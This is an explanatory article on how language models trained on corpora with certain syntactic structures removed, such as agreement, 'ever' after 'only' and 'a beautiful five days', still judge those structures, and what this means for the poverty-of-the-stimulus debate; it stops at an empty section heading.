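# How language models generalise to syntactic structures removed from their training data

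## What it means to withhold a structure, and why researchers do it

To withhold a syntactic structure, computational linguists delete every sentence that contains it from a large body of text, train a language model on the remaining text, called the filtered corpus, and test whether the model can still tell correct uses of the structure from incorrect ones. They do this to find out which sentences teach a model which parts of grammar. The results bear on whether language models learn rules or memorise examples, and on an older dispute in linguistics about whether children could learn grammar from what they hear without some inborn knowledge of it.

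Subject-verb agreement gives a simple example. In "A sketch of lights doesn't appear", the verb agrees with the singular "sketch", even though the plural "lights" is right next to it. Suppose researchers delete every sentence whose subject contains a prepositional phrase such as "of lights". The remaining text still has sentences like "The sketch doesn't appear" and "She bought a sketch of lights", but none with a subject like "a sketch of lights". The researchers train a model on this text and then test whether it gives a higher probability to "A sketch of lights doesn't appear" than to "A sketch of lights don't appear".

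A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to words in context. Most current ones learn by predicting the next word, as Millière (2024), in *Language Models as Models of Language*, explains. Given the beginning of a text, the model produces a probability for every word in its vocabulary, and training adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the words that really came next receive higher probabilities. The probability of a whole sentence is the product of these predictions:

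P(w₁ … wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

The two strings about the sketch share their first four words, so the probabilities of those words cancel when the strings are compared. The comparison then depends on the probability of "doesn't" or "don't" after "A sketch of lights", multiplied by the probability of "appear" after that. If a model gave "doesn't" a probability of 0.004 and "don't" 0.002, and "appear" was equally likely after both, the grammatical sentence would be twice as probable. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, call the difference between the two log-probabilities the margin. Here it is log 2, or about 0.69, and any margin above zero counts as a pass.

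Two nearly identical sentences of this kind, one grammatical and one not, form a minimal pair. Because almost everything else is the same, rare words or an odd topic lower both probabilities about equally. The standard collection is BLiMP, the Benchmark of Linguistic Minimal Pairs, published in 2020. Warstadt (2023), in *Language Models and Human Language Acquisition*, describes it as 67 contrasts in 12 broad categories, with 1,000 pairs for each contrast. A model that guessed would pass half of the pairs. Accuracy is the share of pairs that the model passes, regardless of how much the two probabilities differ.

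Three kinds of model recur in this research. An n-gram model counts short word sequences. A 5-gram model, for instance, predicts each word from the four before it, and falls back on shorter sequences when those four never appeared together in its training text. It doesn't represent subjects, so if "lights don't" is common in that text, this will push it towards the wrong answer in the sketch example. An LSTM reads word by word and carries a memory forward, so a singular subject can in principle affect a verb much later. A transformer, the type of model behind virtually all modern language models, uses a mechanism called attention to draw on all the words in its context at once. Researchers keep the n-gram model as a baseline because any test it passes can be solved with shallow word counts.

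### Why researchers retrain the model

Testing a finished model on the same pair would reveal little about why it passes. Its training text would have contained many sentences like "The box of nails is heavy", and counting them would not show whether the model needed them. Warstadt (2022), in *Artificial Neural Networks as Models of Human Language Acquisition*, makes this point about corpus studies in general. As long as the informative sentences are present in any quantity, there is no obvious way to determine whether they are necessary. For the English question rule, which that work studies, Warstadt estimates that models with billions of words of training text had probably been trained on about a hundred thousand sentences that reveal the rule.

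Researchers therefore train at least two models from scratch, starting from random internal values. The full-corpus model trains on the text before the deletion, and the filtered model trains on the text after it. Both use the same architecture and training settings. In the strictest version, which Dai and colleagues use, they also share the same starting values and train on the sentences in the same order. Any difference in accuracy then comes from the deletion or from chance variation between training runs, which researchers average out by training several models. The accuracy change is the filtered model's accuracy minus the full-corpus model's, so if the full-corpus model gets 90% of the pairs right and the filtered model gets 84%, the change is minus 6 points.

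A change near zero is informative only if the full-corpus model had learned the structure, which is not always the case. On one test of questions, Dai and colleagues' full-corpus models passed only 31% of the pairs, which is worse than guessing.

Deletion can also remove more than intended. The filter in the example would remove "The man in the hat laughed", although "laughed" has the same form for singular and plural subjects and so gives no evidence about agreement. Deletion also shrinks the corpus, so Warstadt added other filtered text until both models had about the same number of words. To check whether the deletion had damaged the model's grammar in general, Warstadt ran the models on the whole of BLiMP and found that accuracy on unrelated contrasts did not fall.

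This is practical only because the models are small. An LSTM with 71 million parameters, the kind used in the first of these studies, took about 40 hours to train on a single graphics card.

### Direct and indirect evidence

Direct evidence for a structure is the training sentences that contain it, and indirect evidence is sentences that lack it but carry information about it. For the sketch example, "The sketch doesn't appear" is indirect evidence because it shows that "sketch" takes a singular verb. "She bought a sketch of lights" may also help, by showing that "of lights" attaches to "sketch" inside one phrase. "The sketch that the critics admired doesn't appear" may help too, because it has a plural noun between subject and verb but no prepositional phrase.

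Evidence for a structure can be more or less direct. Yang, Bisazza and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument*, describe a learner who works out sentences like "That book, I like" from questions like "What do you like?", since English puts a phrase at the front in both. Warstadt goes further and counts any pattern that depends on phrases instead of word order as some evidence for any other such pattern. The researcher who writes the filter decides what counts as direct evidence, and two researchers may decide differently.

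Linguists also distinguish positive evidence, which shows what is acceptable in a language, from negative evidence, which shows what is not. A parent who corrects a child's sentence supplies negative evidence. Many linguists have held that children rely on positive evidence alone, as *Can Language Models Induce Grammatical Knowledge from Indirect Evidence?* (2024) recounts. A model trained on ordinary text is in a similar position because nothing in the text marks a sentence as wrong.

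Some filters remove only part of a structure. For example, a researcher can delete passive sentences that contain the verbs used in the test and leave every other passive in place. The model still trains on passives and has to extend the pattern to verbs it has not seen in the passive. This is a different task from handling a structure it has never seen, and probably an easier one. Three of the filters that Dai and colleagues take from earlier work are of this narrower kind: those for passives, for regular and irregular plurals, and for agreement between a noun and a word like "this" or "these". A good score with these filters shows that the model does not need to see each word in each pattern, but not that it could handle a pattern without seeing any examples of it.

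### The poverty of the stimulus

Noam Chomsky argued that people acquire the unconscious rules of their language with the help of an innate language faculty, which he called universal grammar. The main argument for this faculty is the poverty of the stimulus, where the stimulus is the language a child hears. Yang and colleagues set out the argument in five steps, roughly as follows.

1. A learner has to find the correct generalisation, h₀, in a set of possible ones, H = {h₀, h₁, …, hₙ}.
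2. The learner's input is finite, noisy and sometimes ambiguous or misleading, and it does not rule out most of the competitors.
3. Learners nevertheless acquire h₀ reliably.
4. It is not obvious how a learning procedure with no special provision for language could pick out h₀ from that input.
5. Learners must therefore have biases specific to language that guide them to h₀.

The classic case is the English yes/no question. To turn "The zebra does chuckle" into "Does the zebra chuckle?", a child could move either the first auxiliary verb or the main clause's auxiliary to the front. Both rules work here, but they give different results for "The man who has gone has seen the cat". Moving the main clause's auxiliary gives "Has the man who has gone seen the cat?", while moving the first gives the ungrammatical "Has the man who gone has seen the cat?" Sentences that distinguish the rules are rare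 in speech to children, yet in experiments published by Stephen Crain and Mineharu Nakayama in 1987, children from about four and a half consistently used the main-clause rule. Pearl (2021) describes the general situation as unresolvable ambiguity in the data.

Researchers also disputed how rare the deciding sentences are. Pullum and Scholz (2002), in *Empirical assessment of stimulus poverty arguments*, examined four standard examples of the argument and concluded that none held up. For yes/no questions, they estimated that the deciding sentences make up about 1% of all questions in typical texts. Legate and Yang (2002), in *Empirical re-assessment of stimulus poverty arguments*, replied that showing such sentences exist does not show there are enough of them. They lowered the estimate to 0.07%, whereas the figure was 1.2% for two other pieces of grammar that children master at about the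 same age, around three years and two months. If a learner without inborn biases needs roughly equal evidence for equally simple choices, the evidence for the question rule is about 17 times too rare.

Both sides were counting direct evidence. In its most general form, the empiricist answer is that the input is rich enough for a learner with powerful all-purpose abilities, such as tracking which words and phrases occur together. Amy Perfors, Joshua Tenenbaum and Terry Regier made a more specific argument in 2011. They argued that a child may never hear a sentence that decides between the two question rules, but English as a whole is much simpler to describe in terms of nested phrases than in terms of word order, and a learner who already describes English in terms of phrases for other reasons will do the same for questions. Warstadt calls this the Indirect Evidence Hypothesis. If it is right,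 step 2 is mistaken, no matter how rare the deciding sentences are.

Researchers can't test the hypothesis on children, because they would have to keep a kind of sentence from them for years. They can, however, filter those sentences out of a language model's training data. This removes the direct evidence for the structure, and the model is a general-purpose network with no built-in rules of grammar. If it still passes a test on the structure, that is evidence against step 4 for that structure, at least for learners of this kind. How far the result applies to children is a separate question.

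### How the method arose

The first studies each dealt with a single construction. In *Language Models Use Monotonicity to Assess NPI Licensing*, Jumelet, Denić and colleagues (2021) introduced a method they called filtered corpus training to study words like "any" and "ever". English allows these words only in some environments, so "Mary didn't eat any cookies" is grammatical but "Mary ate any cookies" is not. The researchers distinguished nine environments that allow such words, including negation, conditionals and adverbs like "rarely". For each environment, they took about 90 million words of Wikipedia and removed the sentences in which such a word followed that environment. The corpus for adverbs like "rarely", for example, would exclude "Mary rarely ate any cookies" but keep "Mary rarely ate cookies". They trained three LSTMs on each corpus.

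To score the models, they compared only the probability of the critical word in a permitted and a forbidden environment, because other words can distort a sentence's total probability. Accuracy fell in all nine environments, by 2 to 15 points, and stayed between 65% and 89%. Guessing would score 50%, so the models had evidently generalised something from the other eight environments. But accuracy on conditionals fell from 80% to 65%, which halved the models' lead over guessing, so a good part of their earlier success there had depended on familiar word combinations.

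Warstadt's 2022 study examined yes/no questions. Its filter deleted sentences that had both a question-like word order and more than one verb that could have moved. By Warstadt's estimate, it caught 99% of the direct evidence, but only about half of what it removed was direct evidence. Warstadt trained 48 transformers on one million to one billion words of written or spoken English, with or without the filter. The best billion-word models did about as well with the filter as without it. Models trained on less text often did no better than a 5-gram model. On average, the filter lowered accuracy for models trained on written English, perhaps because it had removed so many questions that weren't direct evidence. Warstadt interprets the results as support for the Indirect Evidence Hypothesis, with several caveats. This seems fair, since clear success appears only at a billion words.

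Later work has widened the range of structures, most notably with a set of fifteen filters in 2024, and researchers have drawn three conclusions from it. Some hold that related sentences are enough for a model to learn a structure it has not seen. Jumelet (2024), in *Finding Structure in Language Models*, claims that language models can generalise from such indirect evidence. Others hold that models learn particular patterns but miss the general rule behind them, citing results such as the weak generalisation in *Can Language Models Induce Grammatical Knowledge from Indirect Evidence?* and constructions to which models fail to generalise at all. Still others hold that the tests cannot yet be compared with human learning, because models and children differ too much in what they start with and what input they receive. *What Artificial Neural Networks Can Tell Us About Human Language Acquisition*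 (2022) estimated that the most effective models of its day were trained on roughly a thousand times as much language as a typical child has available.

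## The view that related sentences are enough: fifteen filters

Earlier studies had each withheld one kind of structure. In *Filtered Corpus Training (FiCT) Shows that Language Models Can Generalize*, Patil, Jumelet and colleagues (2024) built fifteen filters to remove different structures from the training text. For most filters, models trained without the structure judged it almost as well as models trained with it. The researchers concluded that models don't strictly need direct examples of a structure, because they can work out its grammar from much less direct evidence. They also concluded, more narrowly, that memorisation alone cannot explain why language models succeed at grammar, since the filtered text didn't contain the sentences to memorise.

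### Filters and training

The starting corpus was 83 million tokens (words and punctuation marks) of English Wikipedia, in 3.05 million sentences. A parser, a program that analyses grammar, labelled each word's part of speech and linked it to the word it depends on. Each filter is a pattern over these labels and links, sometimes combined with a list of words. The filter used to withhold subjects like "a sketch of lights", for example, matches a verb whose subject is a noun with a second noun attached to it by a preposition. That pattern matched 18.5% of all sentences.

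The researchers preferred to make the filters too broad rather than too narrow, and accepted that this would also remove some harmless sentences. The filters matched between 92% and 100% of the BLiMP test sentences, so a few sentences with the withheld structure probably stayed in the training text.

They then cut every corpus, including the unfiltered one, to the same size of 2.4 million sentences. The number of tokens still varied by up to 4.2%, because some filters mostly remove long sentences. They trained ten models on each of the 16 corpora, 160 in total: five transformers with 67.1 million parameters each and five LSTMs with 68.0 million each.

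The table lists each filter with the change in accuracy on the tests it targets. If a filter targets several tests, the figure is the average change.

| Withheld structure | What the filter removes | Sentences removed | Transformers | LSTMs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject with a prepositional phrase | whole structure | 18.5% | −7.9 | −23.2 |
| Subject with a relative clause | whole structure | 2.8% | −8.7 | −8.3 |
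| Singular and plural nouns as subjects | only the tests' nouns | 11.3% | −6.4 | −3.8 |
| "These" + adjective + noun | whole structure | 1.1% | −6.4 | −4.3 |
| "These" + noun | only the tests' nouns | 0.5% | −1.8 | −2.8 |
| Passive | only the tests' verbs | 2.7% | −9.8 | −9.1 |
| "There are" + quantifier | only five quantifiers | 1.2% | −12.1 | −16.4 |
| "At least", "at most" in objects | whole structure | 7.3% | −1.1 | −4.6 |
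| "Ever", "any" after "only" | whole structure | 0.09% | −13.5 | −4.3 |
| "Ever", "any" with negation | whole structure | 0.5% | +1.4 | −2.2 |
| "Ever", "any" in questions | whole structure | 0.01% | −8.2 | −5.0 |
| "Herself" after a relative clause | whole structure | 0.01% | +3.3 | −2.8 |
| "She" or "herself" as subject | whole structure | 1.5% | −1.5 | −0.5 |
| "Him" or "himself" across clauses | whole structure | 0.4% | +1.0 | +0.9 |
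| "It's herself who …" | whole structure | 0.01% | +2.4 | +5.1 |

The filters leave very different evidence in the training data. After the first filter, a model can still learn about agreement from simple subjects and about phrases like "a sketch of lights" from objects, and combine the two.

The filter for "only" deletes every sentence in which a word like "ever" follows "only", such as "Only students have ever complained about morning classes". It keeps other sentences with "only", as well as sentences with "ever" after negation or in its other usual places. The model therefore has to learn that "only" resembles negation in allowing words like "ever" to follow it.

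The filter for "there are" concerns which quantifiers can follow the phrase. English allows "There are many people here" but not "There are all people here". The filter deletes "there are" sentences only when they contain one of the five permitted quantifiers in the test: "a", "no", "some", "few" and "many". A sentence like "There are several people here" stays, and the model has to generalise from "several" to "many" but not to "all". The filter therefore removes the structure only with certain words, although Patil and colleagues class it with those that remove a whole structure.

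The passive filter likewise deletes only passives of the tested verbs, such as "Jeffrey's sons are insulted by Tina". A model can still learn from active sentences like "Tina insulted Jeffrey's sons" that "insult" takes an object, and from passives of other verbs that verbs with objects can be made passive. "Smile" takes no object, so the model should find "Jeffrey's sons are smiled by Tina" less probable than the sentence with "insulted".

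### Measuring the loss

The researchers measured the loss by the change in accuracy from the average of the five full-corpus models, and by the margin between the log-probabilities of the two sentences in a pair. Accuracy is the share of pairs with a positive margin, while the margin shows how much more probable the right sentence is under the model.

When subjects with prepositional phrases were filtered out of the training data, accuracy on that structure fell from 82.1% to 74.2% for transformers and from 81.3% to 58.1% for LSTMs. Guessing would score 50%, so the transformers kept about three quarters of their lead over guessing and the LSTMs only about a quarter. Neither fall is likely to be due to chance. The other fourteen filters, which did not target this structure, changed accuracy on the same test by less than three points in either direction.

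The average margin shows the same difference. It fell from 2.5 to 1.5 for transformers and from 1.7 to 0.4 for LSTMs. In natural logarithms, a margin of 2.5 makes the grammatical sentence about twelve times as probable as the other, and a margin of 0.4 makes it only one and a half times as probable. So the transformers recovered most of the pattern from other sentences, and the LSTMs recovered little of it. (An illustration at the start of the paper has a fall from 81.3% to 74.2%, but this pairs the full-corpus LSTM with the filtered transformer.)

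The margin can also fall sharply when accuracy barely changes. In "Tara thinks that she sounded like Wayne", replacing "she" with "herself" makes the sentence ungrammatical. LSTMs and transformers both passed every such pair when trained on the full corpus, and still passed more than 99% with the filter. Yet the margin fell from 8.3 to 4.9 for LSTMs and to 4.5 for transformers, which means the grammatical sentence went from about 4,000 times as probable as the ungrammatical one to about 100 times. The deleted sentences had contributed a good deal to the margin, but it was so large to begin with that almost no answers changed.

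Patil and colleagues found that, for most filters, removing the direct evidence makes a model less certain but lowers accuracy only where the original margin was small. A small change in accuracy therefore means that the remaining sentences were enough to keep the model choosing correctly, though the direct evidence may still have had an effect.

### Averages and exceptions

Averaged over the fifteen filters, accuracy on the targeted tests fell by 4.6 points for transformers and 5.4 for LSTMs. The filtered models still passed 68.8% and 66.7% of the pairs, respectively, so transformers lost about a fifth of their lead over guessing and LSTMs about a quarter. Patil and colleagues argue that the losses would have been much larger throughout if models depended on direct examples. This is a fair reading of the averages, because a model that had only stored word combinations from the deleted sentences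 should have fallen to about 50%.

There are large exceptions, though. The most striking is for pairs like "Only Bill would ever complain" and "Even Bill would ever complain", where the transformers' accuracy fell from 92.4% to 63.1% and the LSTMs' from 98.4% to 91.5%. The filter had removed fewer than 3,000 of the three million sentences. For the transformers, these few direct examples mattered more than all the remaining sentences with "ever" and "any".

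The averages for "only" in the table are smaller because the filter also targets a second test, on which transformers gained 2.2 points and LSTMs lost 1.6. The two sentences in that test contain the same words in a different order, as in "Only those doctors who Karla respects ever …" against "Those doctors who only Karla respects ever …".

The researchers also name the filters for "there are" and for prepositional phrases as exceptions. The filter for relative clauses in the subject, as in "Boys that aren't disturbing Natalie suffer", lowered the scores of both kinds of model from about 70% to about 61%. The passive filter lowered their scores by about the same amount from about the same level. Because guessing would score 50%, a loss of nine points removed nearly half of the models' advantage over chance.

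The size of the loss also depends on which words a test uses. One test has pairs like "The woman cleans every public park" and "The women cleans every public park", and its filter deletes every sentence with "woman", "women" or another tested noun as the subject. Transformers' scores fell from 90.4% to 75.0% on this test, but by only 2.4 to 5.1 points on the three other tests for the same filter.

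### Better prediction did not bring better generalisation

Researchers usually judge a language model by its perplexity, which measures how well it predicts unseen text. For a text of N tokens it is

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log P(wᵢ | w₁ … wᵢ₋₁))

A perplexity of 50 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 50 equally likely words, so lower is better. On unseen Wikipedia text, transformers had an average perplexity of 47.1 and LSTMs 53.6, and the transformers did better on all 16 corpora.

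Transformers were slightly more accurate across all 67 BLiMP tests, at 71.9% against 70.4%. On the tests aimed at withheld structures, the researchers found no significant difference in accuracy or in accuracy change. They concluded that a model's perplexity does not predict how well it generalises from indirect evidence, and that researchers who care about such generalisation have to test for it directly.

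The practical advice is sound, but the evidence for the general claim is thin. The comparison involves only two architectures, and their accuracy changes vary widely from filter to filter. The average difference of 0.8 points has a standard error of about 1.4, so a true difference of three points in either direction could easily have gone undetected. The transformers' advantage in predicting Wikipedia text also did not extend to the grammatical BLiMP test sentences, on which the full-corpus LSTMs had slightly lower perplexity (49.1 against 50.4). This may be one reason why the advantage did not help.

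At one point the paper describes transformers as less capable than LSTMs of robust generalisation. This claim rests on a third comparison, in which the researchers correlated each model type's margins before and after filtering, sentence by sentence. The correlations were higher for LSTMs, which means that filtering changed their pattern of preferences less, but this does not show that those preferences were correct. The paper concludes more cautiously that the two architectures generalise equally well.

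### Tests that the full-corpus models fail

In Patil and colleagues' per-test results, the transformers trained on the full corpus had not clearly learned the structure in five of the 31 targeted tests. The LSTMs trained on the full corpus had not learned it in four of those five. In the examples below, the grammatical version comes first.

| Minimal pair | Transformers, full → filtered | LSTMs, full → filtered |
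|---|---|---|
| "A lot of actresses that thought about Alice healed themselves" / "… herself" | 54.2 → 57.6 | 67.3 → 64.5 |
| "It's herself who Karen criticized" / "It's herself who criticized Karen" | 39.2 → 41.7 | 30.7 → 35.7 |
| "The turtles that are boring me could not ever …" / the same words with "not" moved to before "boring" | 45.4 → 48.5 | 41.4 → 37.3 |
| "Should I ever join?" / "I should ever join." | 37.0 → 28.8 | 26.8 → 21.8 |
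| "An actor arrived at at most 6 lakes" / "No actor arrived at at most 6 lakes" | 54.5 → 58.5 | 52.6 → 52.5 |

None of these changes is informative, except perhaps the LSTMs' change on the first test. A model at 54% is barely above chance, so filtering has little ability to remove. If a model starts at 37%, it usually prefers the wrong sentence, and a rise or fall in its score is weak evidence about what it knows of grammar. LSTMs were also weak on two tests of "himself" across clauses, scoring 55.4% and 57.3% before filtering.

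Such scores can also be unstable. On the pair with "It's herself who", filters aimed at other structures changed the transformers' accuracy by −11.7 to +9.9 points. Dai and colleagues retrained the full-corpus transformers while tracing which sentences matter for the same fifteen structures. Their models scored 55% on this test instead of 39%, though their version of the test left out pairs with words missing from the models' vocabulary. The gain of 2.4 points with the relevant filter is too small to interpret given this much variation.

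Three of the five tests belong to filters that each removed only about 0.01% of the sentences, or a few hundred. The filtered corpora were almost identical to the full corpus, so the comparison could hardly have produced a large difference even if direct evidence mattered.

Leaving out every test on which the full-corpus model scored below 60%, and averaging the rest filter by filter as before, gives an accuracy change of −6.1 for transformers and −6.5 for LSTMs. The published averages therefore understate the loss somewhat. But the filtered models still pass about 78% of the pairs in the remaining tests and keep about four fifths of the full-corpus models' lead over guessing. The conclusion that models generalise from indirect evidence still holds for most of the structures the full-corpus models had learned, but it doesn't extend to the structures in the table above.

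Filters that remove a structure only with certain words did not clearly do less damage than the others, even though the model still trains on the structure itself. The three filters that the researchers put in this class lowered transformers' scores by 6.0 points on average and LSTMs' scores by 5.2. On the remaining tests, the other filters lowered them by 6.2 and 6.9 points.

The weak tests matter most for "at least" and "at most". Patil and colleagues treat these quantifiers as especially important because it is unclear which of the remaining sentences could teach a model that they do not go under negation. They take the small drop in accuracy after filtering as a sign that models can use very indirect evidence. But on the test that adds or removes the negation, the models were near 50% even before filtering. They did well only on pairs like "No man has revealed more than 5 forks" and "No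 man has revealed at least 5 forks", where transformers fell from 85.7% to 79.6% and LSTMs from 76.8% to 67.7%. A model could pass many of these pairs just by giving "more than" a higher probability than "at least" before a number, with or without negation. So there is little reason to think that the models had learned the rule at all.

Some failures may come from the scoring rather than the models. "Should I ever join?" and "I should ever join." begin with different words, so a model that gives "Should" a low probability as the first word of a Wikipedia sentence may reject the grammatical version before it reaches "ever". Jumelet and colleagues avoided this by scoring only the critical word. Their LSTMs, trained on the same Wikipedia corpus, scored 72% on simple questions, and 68% after the researchers removed words like "ever" from questions. The test sentences also differed, so the comparison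 isn't exact, but it suggests the models had learned more about "ever" in questions than a score of 27% implies.

In the later study *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained models on filtered corpora of up to 5.6 billion tokens. They took their test pairs for words like "ever" from another collection after noticing problems with the BLiMP data. They also compared the models pair by pair, and treated a structure as learned from the deleted sentences only where the full-corpus model preferred the grammatical version and the filtered model did not.

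### What models could learn about "ever" without examples

If models can judge a structure without direct examples, they must have learned something from other sentences that applies to it, but minimal-pair scores don't show what. In the thesis that includes the fifteen-filter study, Jumelet asks whether the models use general categories that linguists would recognise, and argues that answering this requires looking at their internal states. Jumelet and colleagues had already done so in 2021 for words like "ever" and "any".

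They started from a property of meaning called monotonicity. "Mary didn't eat cookies" implies "Mary didn't eat chocolate cookies", so the inference runs from a general term to a more specific one. Linguists call such an environment downward monotone. "Mary ate cookies" does not imply "Mary ate chocolate cookies", but the reverse inference holds, so this environment is upward monotone. To a good approximation, English allows "ever" and "any" only in downward monotone environments. People seem to make this connection too. The more plausible they find the downward inference in an environment, the more acceptable they find these words there.

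The researchers first tested whether LSTMs distinguish downward monotone environments from upward monotone ones. They trained a linear classifier to tell the two apart using only the model's internal state just before where "ever" would go, for example after "A lady rarely" and after "A lady sometimes". The classifier was right 97% of the time over a mixture of nine environment types.

A classifier could reach that score by recognising individual words like "not" and "rarely". So the researchers also trained it on eight environment types and tested it on the ninth, leaving out each type in turn. It scored above 90% on five of the nine, including 94% on "only". Its lowest score was 66%, on superlatives such as "the oldest dish that". This indicates that the LSTMs represented many, but not all, of these environments in a similar way.

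They then removed every sentence that contained any of 40 expressions like "ever" and "any", and trained new LSTMs. The classifier still scored 95% on the mixture. The models had therefore formed the category from ordinary sentences with negation, conditionals and so on, without any examples of the expressions whose grammar depends on it. Indirect evidence would have to supply this kind of knowledge.

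To connect the category to the model's predictions, the researchers compared the classifier's weights with the LSTM's. The LSTM has a list of numerical weights for each word in its vocabulary, and it gives a word a high probability when its internal state fits that word's weights. The classifier has a list of the same length, so the researchers ranked all 50,000 words by how closely their weights matched the classifier's. Eleven words like "any", "ever" and "yet" had a median rank of 9, compared with about 25,000 expected by chance. The LSTM therefore predicts these words using information very close to that which separates downward from upward environments.

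Finally, they repeated the comparison on the LSTMs trained without "ever" and similar words in one environment, using a classifier for that environment alone. The match became weaker. The median rank went from 449 to 1,418 for "only", from 28 to 1,152 for sentences with "not", and from 1,121 to 6,634 for conditionals. For simple questions it went from 14,124 to 28,670, which is no better than chance. The researchers call the decline slight, which seems to understate some of these changes, but the match stayed far better than chance in eight of the nine environments.

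A model could plausibly handle "only … ever" without examples by learning from other sentences that "only" belongs in the same group as negation, learning from negated sentences that this group allows "ever", and extending the pattern. The LSTMs' results fit this account. They lost 6.9 points on "only" in the fifteen-filter study and 10 points, from 84% to 74%, in the earlier one.

The transformers' loss of 29.3 points fits it much less well. Jumelet and colleagues studied only LSTMs, so it is unclear whether transformers form a weaker category, or form the category but rely more on familiar combinations like "only … ever". Their method also shows only that the information is present and that it matches the weights for "ever", because they did not alter the information to see whether the predictions changed.

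They also left open whether the models learn the inferences themselves or some other property that these environments share. *Unpacking Let Alone* (2025), a later study of a different expression, gives some reason to doubt that models learn the inferences. It examined models trained on the BabyLM corpus, about 100 million words of English chosen to approximate what a child encounters before adulthood. The researchers removed 2,312 sentences containing "let alone" or related phrases such as "much less" and "not to mention". The models generalised to the form of the construction but not to its meaning, which depends on a scale, as in "He can't walk, let alone run". Even the models trained on the unfiltered corpus showed no sensitivity to that scale.

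## The view that related sentences are enough: "a beautiful five days"

The fifteen-filter study did not show which of the remaining sentences the models had learned each structure from. Misra and Mahowald (2024), in *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, studied this question for one unusual English construction, phrases like "a beautiful five days". They removed these phrases from the training text, then made further versions that also left out more common patterns the models might have learned the construction from. If models do worse without a pattern, it presumably helped them learn the construction.

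Misra and Mahowald chose a rare structure because people accept some sentences that they have probably never encountered. For example, the pattern in "surprising though it may be" is uncommon in English, and many speakers may never have heard the longer "surprising though I know it may be", yet they find it grammatical. Some linguists take such cases as a sign of inborn knowledge. In 2023 Christopher Potts suggested that speakers might instead learn the pattern from comparatives like "They are happier than we are", which are extremely common and share some of its abstract structure. Misra and Mahowald extended this idea into a general hypothesis that language models handle rare structures by using what they have learned from more frequent, related ones.

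### An odd phrase

"A beautiful five days" departs from the usual rules of English in two ways. "A" normally goes with a singular noun, but "days" is plural. Numerals normally come before adjectives, as in "five beautiful days", but here the adjective comes first. The phrase needs both the adjective and the numeral, since "a five days" and "a beautiful days" are ungrammatical. Not every adjective fits. "An astonishing 200 pages" is fine but "a blue five pencils" is not, apparently because a colour describes each pencil rather than the five as a group. Linguists call this the AANN construction, after its article, adjective, numeral and noun.

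The training text was the BabyLM corpus, which has 11.5 million utterances. The researchers' search pattern found 2,448 examples of the construction, about one in every 4,700 utterances. The pattern counts "few", "dozen" and "many" as numerals when an adjective comes before them, so it also matches "a beautiful few days" and "a great many days". It does not match "a few days", because no adjective comes between "a" and "few".

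The models were transformers with 97 million parameters, and each took 21 hours to train on one graphics card. Misra and Mahowald trained six for each version of the corpus, 114 in total, and averaged the results of three of each six. Whenever they removed text, they repeated other sentences to restore the corpus to its original number of tokens.

### How the test works

The test sentences come from *A Discerning Several Thousand Judgments* (Mahowald, 2023), which filled templates such as "It lasted …" and "We congratulated …" with many combinations of adjective, numeral and noun. People had rated 3,420 of these sentences for acceptability from 1 to 10. Misra and Mahowald kept those rated above 7 and dropped four whose phrases occurred in the training text, which left 2,027. Even the models trained on the full corpus therefore had to judge combinations they had not seen. Having memorised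 "a beautiful five days" would not by itself lead a model to accept "a beautiful four days".

Each phrase has four corrupted versions. For "a beautiful five days" they would be:

- "a five beautiful days", with the adjective and numeral swapped
- "beautiful five days", without the article
- "a five days", without the adjective
- "a beautiful days", without the numeral

A model passes only if it scores the grammatical phrase above all four, so the test is stricter than a single minimal pair.

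Raw probabilities would distort these comparisons. Three of the corrupted versions are one word shorter than the original, and every additional word lowers a phrase's probability. Rare words lower it as well, although people hardly mind them. In *Do We Need Neural Models to Explain Human Judgments of Acceptability?* (2019), word frequency had a correlation of only 0.2 with acceptability but greatly affected the models' log-probabilities. Misra and Mahowald therefore used a corrected score called the syntactic log-odds ratio, or SLOR. For a phrase C it is

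SLOR(C) = (1 / |C|) × log( P_model(C | preceding words) / P_unigram(C) )

Here |C| is the length of the phrase, P_model is the probability the language model gives it, and P_unigram is the probability it would have if each word occurred independently at its usual frequency. The score measures how much more probable the phrase is, per word, under the model than under word frequencies alone. The researchers recalculated these frequencies for each version of the corpus, so that a removal could not change the scores just by making certain words rarer.

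Suppose a model gives "a beautiful five days" a log-probability of −18 and "a beautiful days" one of −16, so the ungrammatical phrase has the higher raw probability. The correction subtracts the log-probability expected from word frequencies alone, then divides by the number of words. If the expected values are −29 and −21, the corrected scores are (−18 + 29) / 4 = 2.75 and (−16 + 21) / 3 ≈ 1.67, and the grammatical phrase scores higher. The correction doesn't affect the comparison with the swapped version, which has the same words and length, so there the model only has to assign the original order a higher probability.

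### Accuracy with and without the construction

The full-corpus models passed about 70% of the items. Two larger models, GPT-2 XL and Llama-2-7B, passed 78% and 83%, though the researchers had to compare these two on log-probabilities because the word frequencies of their training text were unavailable. Accuracy fell to 47% in models trained without any of the 2,448 examples the researchers had found.

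The baseline for these figures is how often a model would pass by guessing. The 2024 paper put this at 6.25%, or one half to the fourth power, which assumes that the four comparisons are independent. They are not, because the same score for the grammatical phrase enters all four, and a score high enough to beat one corrupted version will probably beat the others too. If a model has no real preference, each of the five versions is equally likely to score highest, so the model passes 20% of the items.

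A short calculation gives the same answer. Let u be the probability that the grammatical phrase, with the score it happens to have, beats any one corrupted version. It then beats all four with probability u⁴. For a model without preferences, u is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, so

chance = ∫₀¹ u⁴ du = 1/5

The figure would be 6.25% only if u were exactly one half for every item. *A Systematic Assessment of Syntactic Generalization in Neural Language Models* (2020) takes the same approach in its grammar tests and calculates chance by assuming that the scores fall in a random order.

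Both results are well above 20%, so the main finding still holds, but the loss looks larger against this baseline. The filtered models kept nearly two thirds of the full-corpus models' lead over a chance level of 6.25%, but only slightly more than half of their lead over 20% (27 points out of 50). Misra and Mahowald call the drop noticeable but perhaps surprisingly small. It could equally be called large, given that they removed only 0.02% of the utterances.

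The 2024 paper also reported 0% accuracy for 2-gram and 4-gram models, and took this as strong evidence that word counts could not explain the transformers' success. In June 2025 Misra and Mahowald added a corrigendum correcting the 4-gram result and the chance level. A score of 0% would in any case have been odd, because a model that scored the versions at random would pass a fifth of the items. To pass none, a model must consistently give some corrupted version a higher score. An n-gram model might do this with "a five days" because "five days" is common and "beautiful five" is rare.

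### Scrambled versions of the construction

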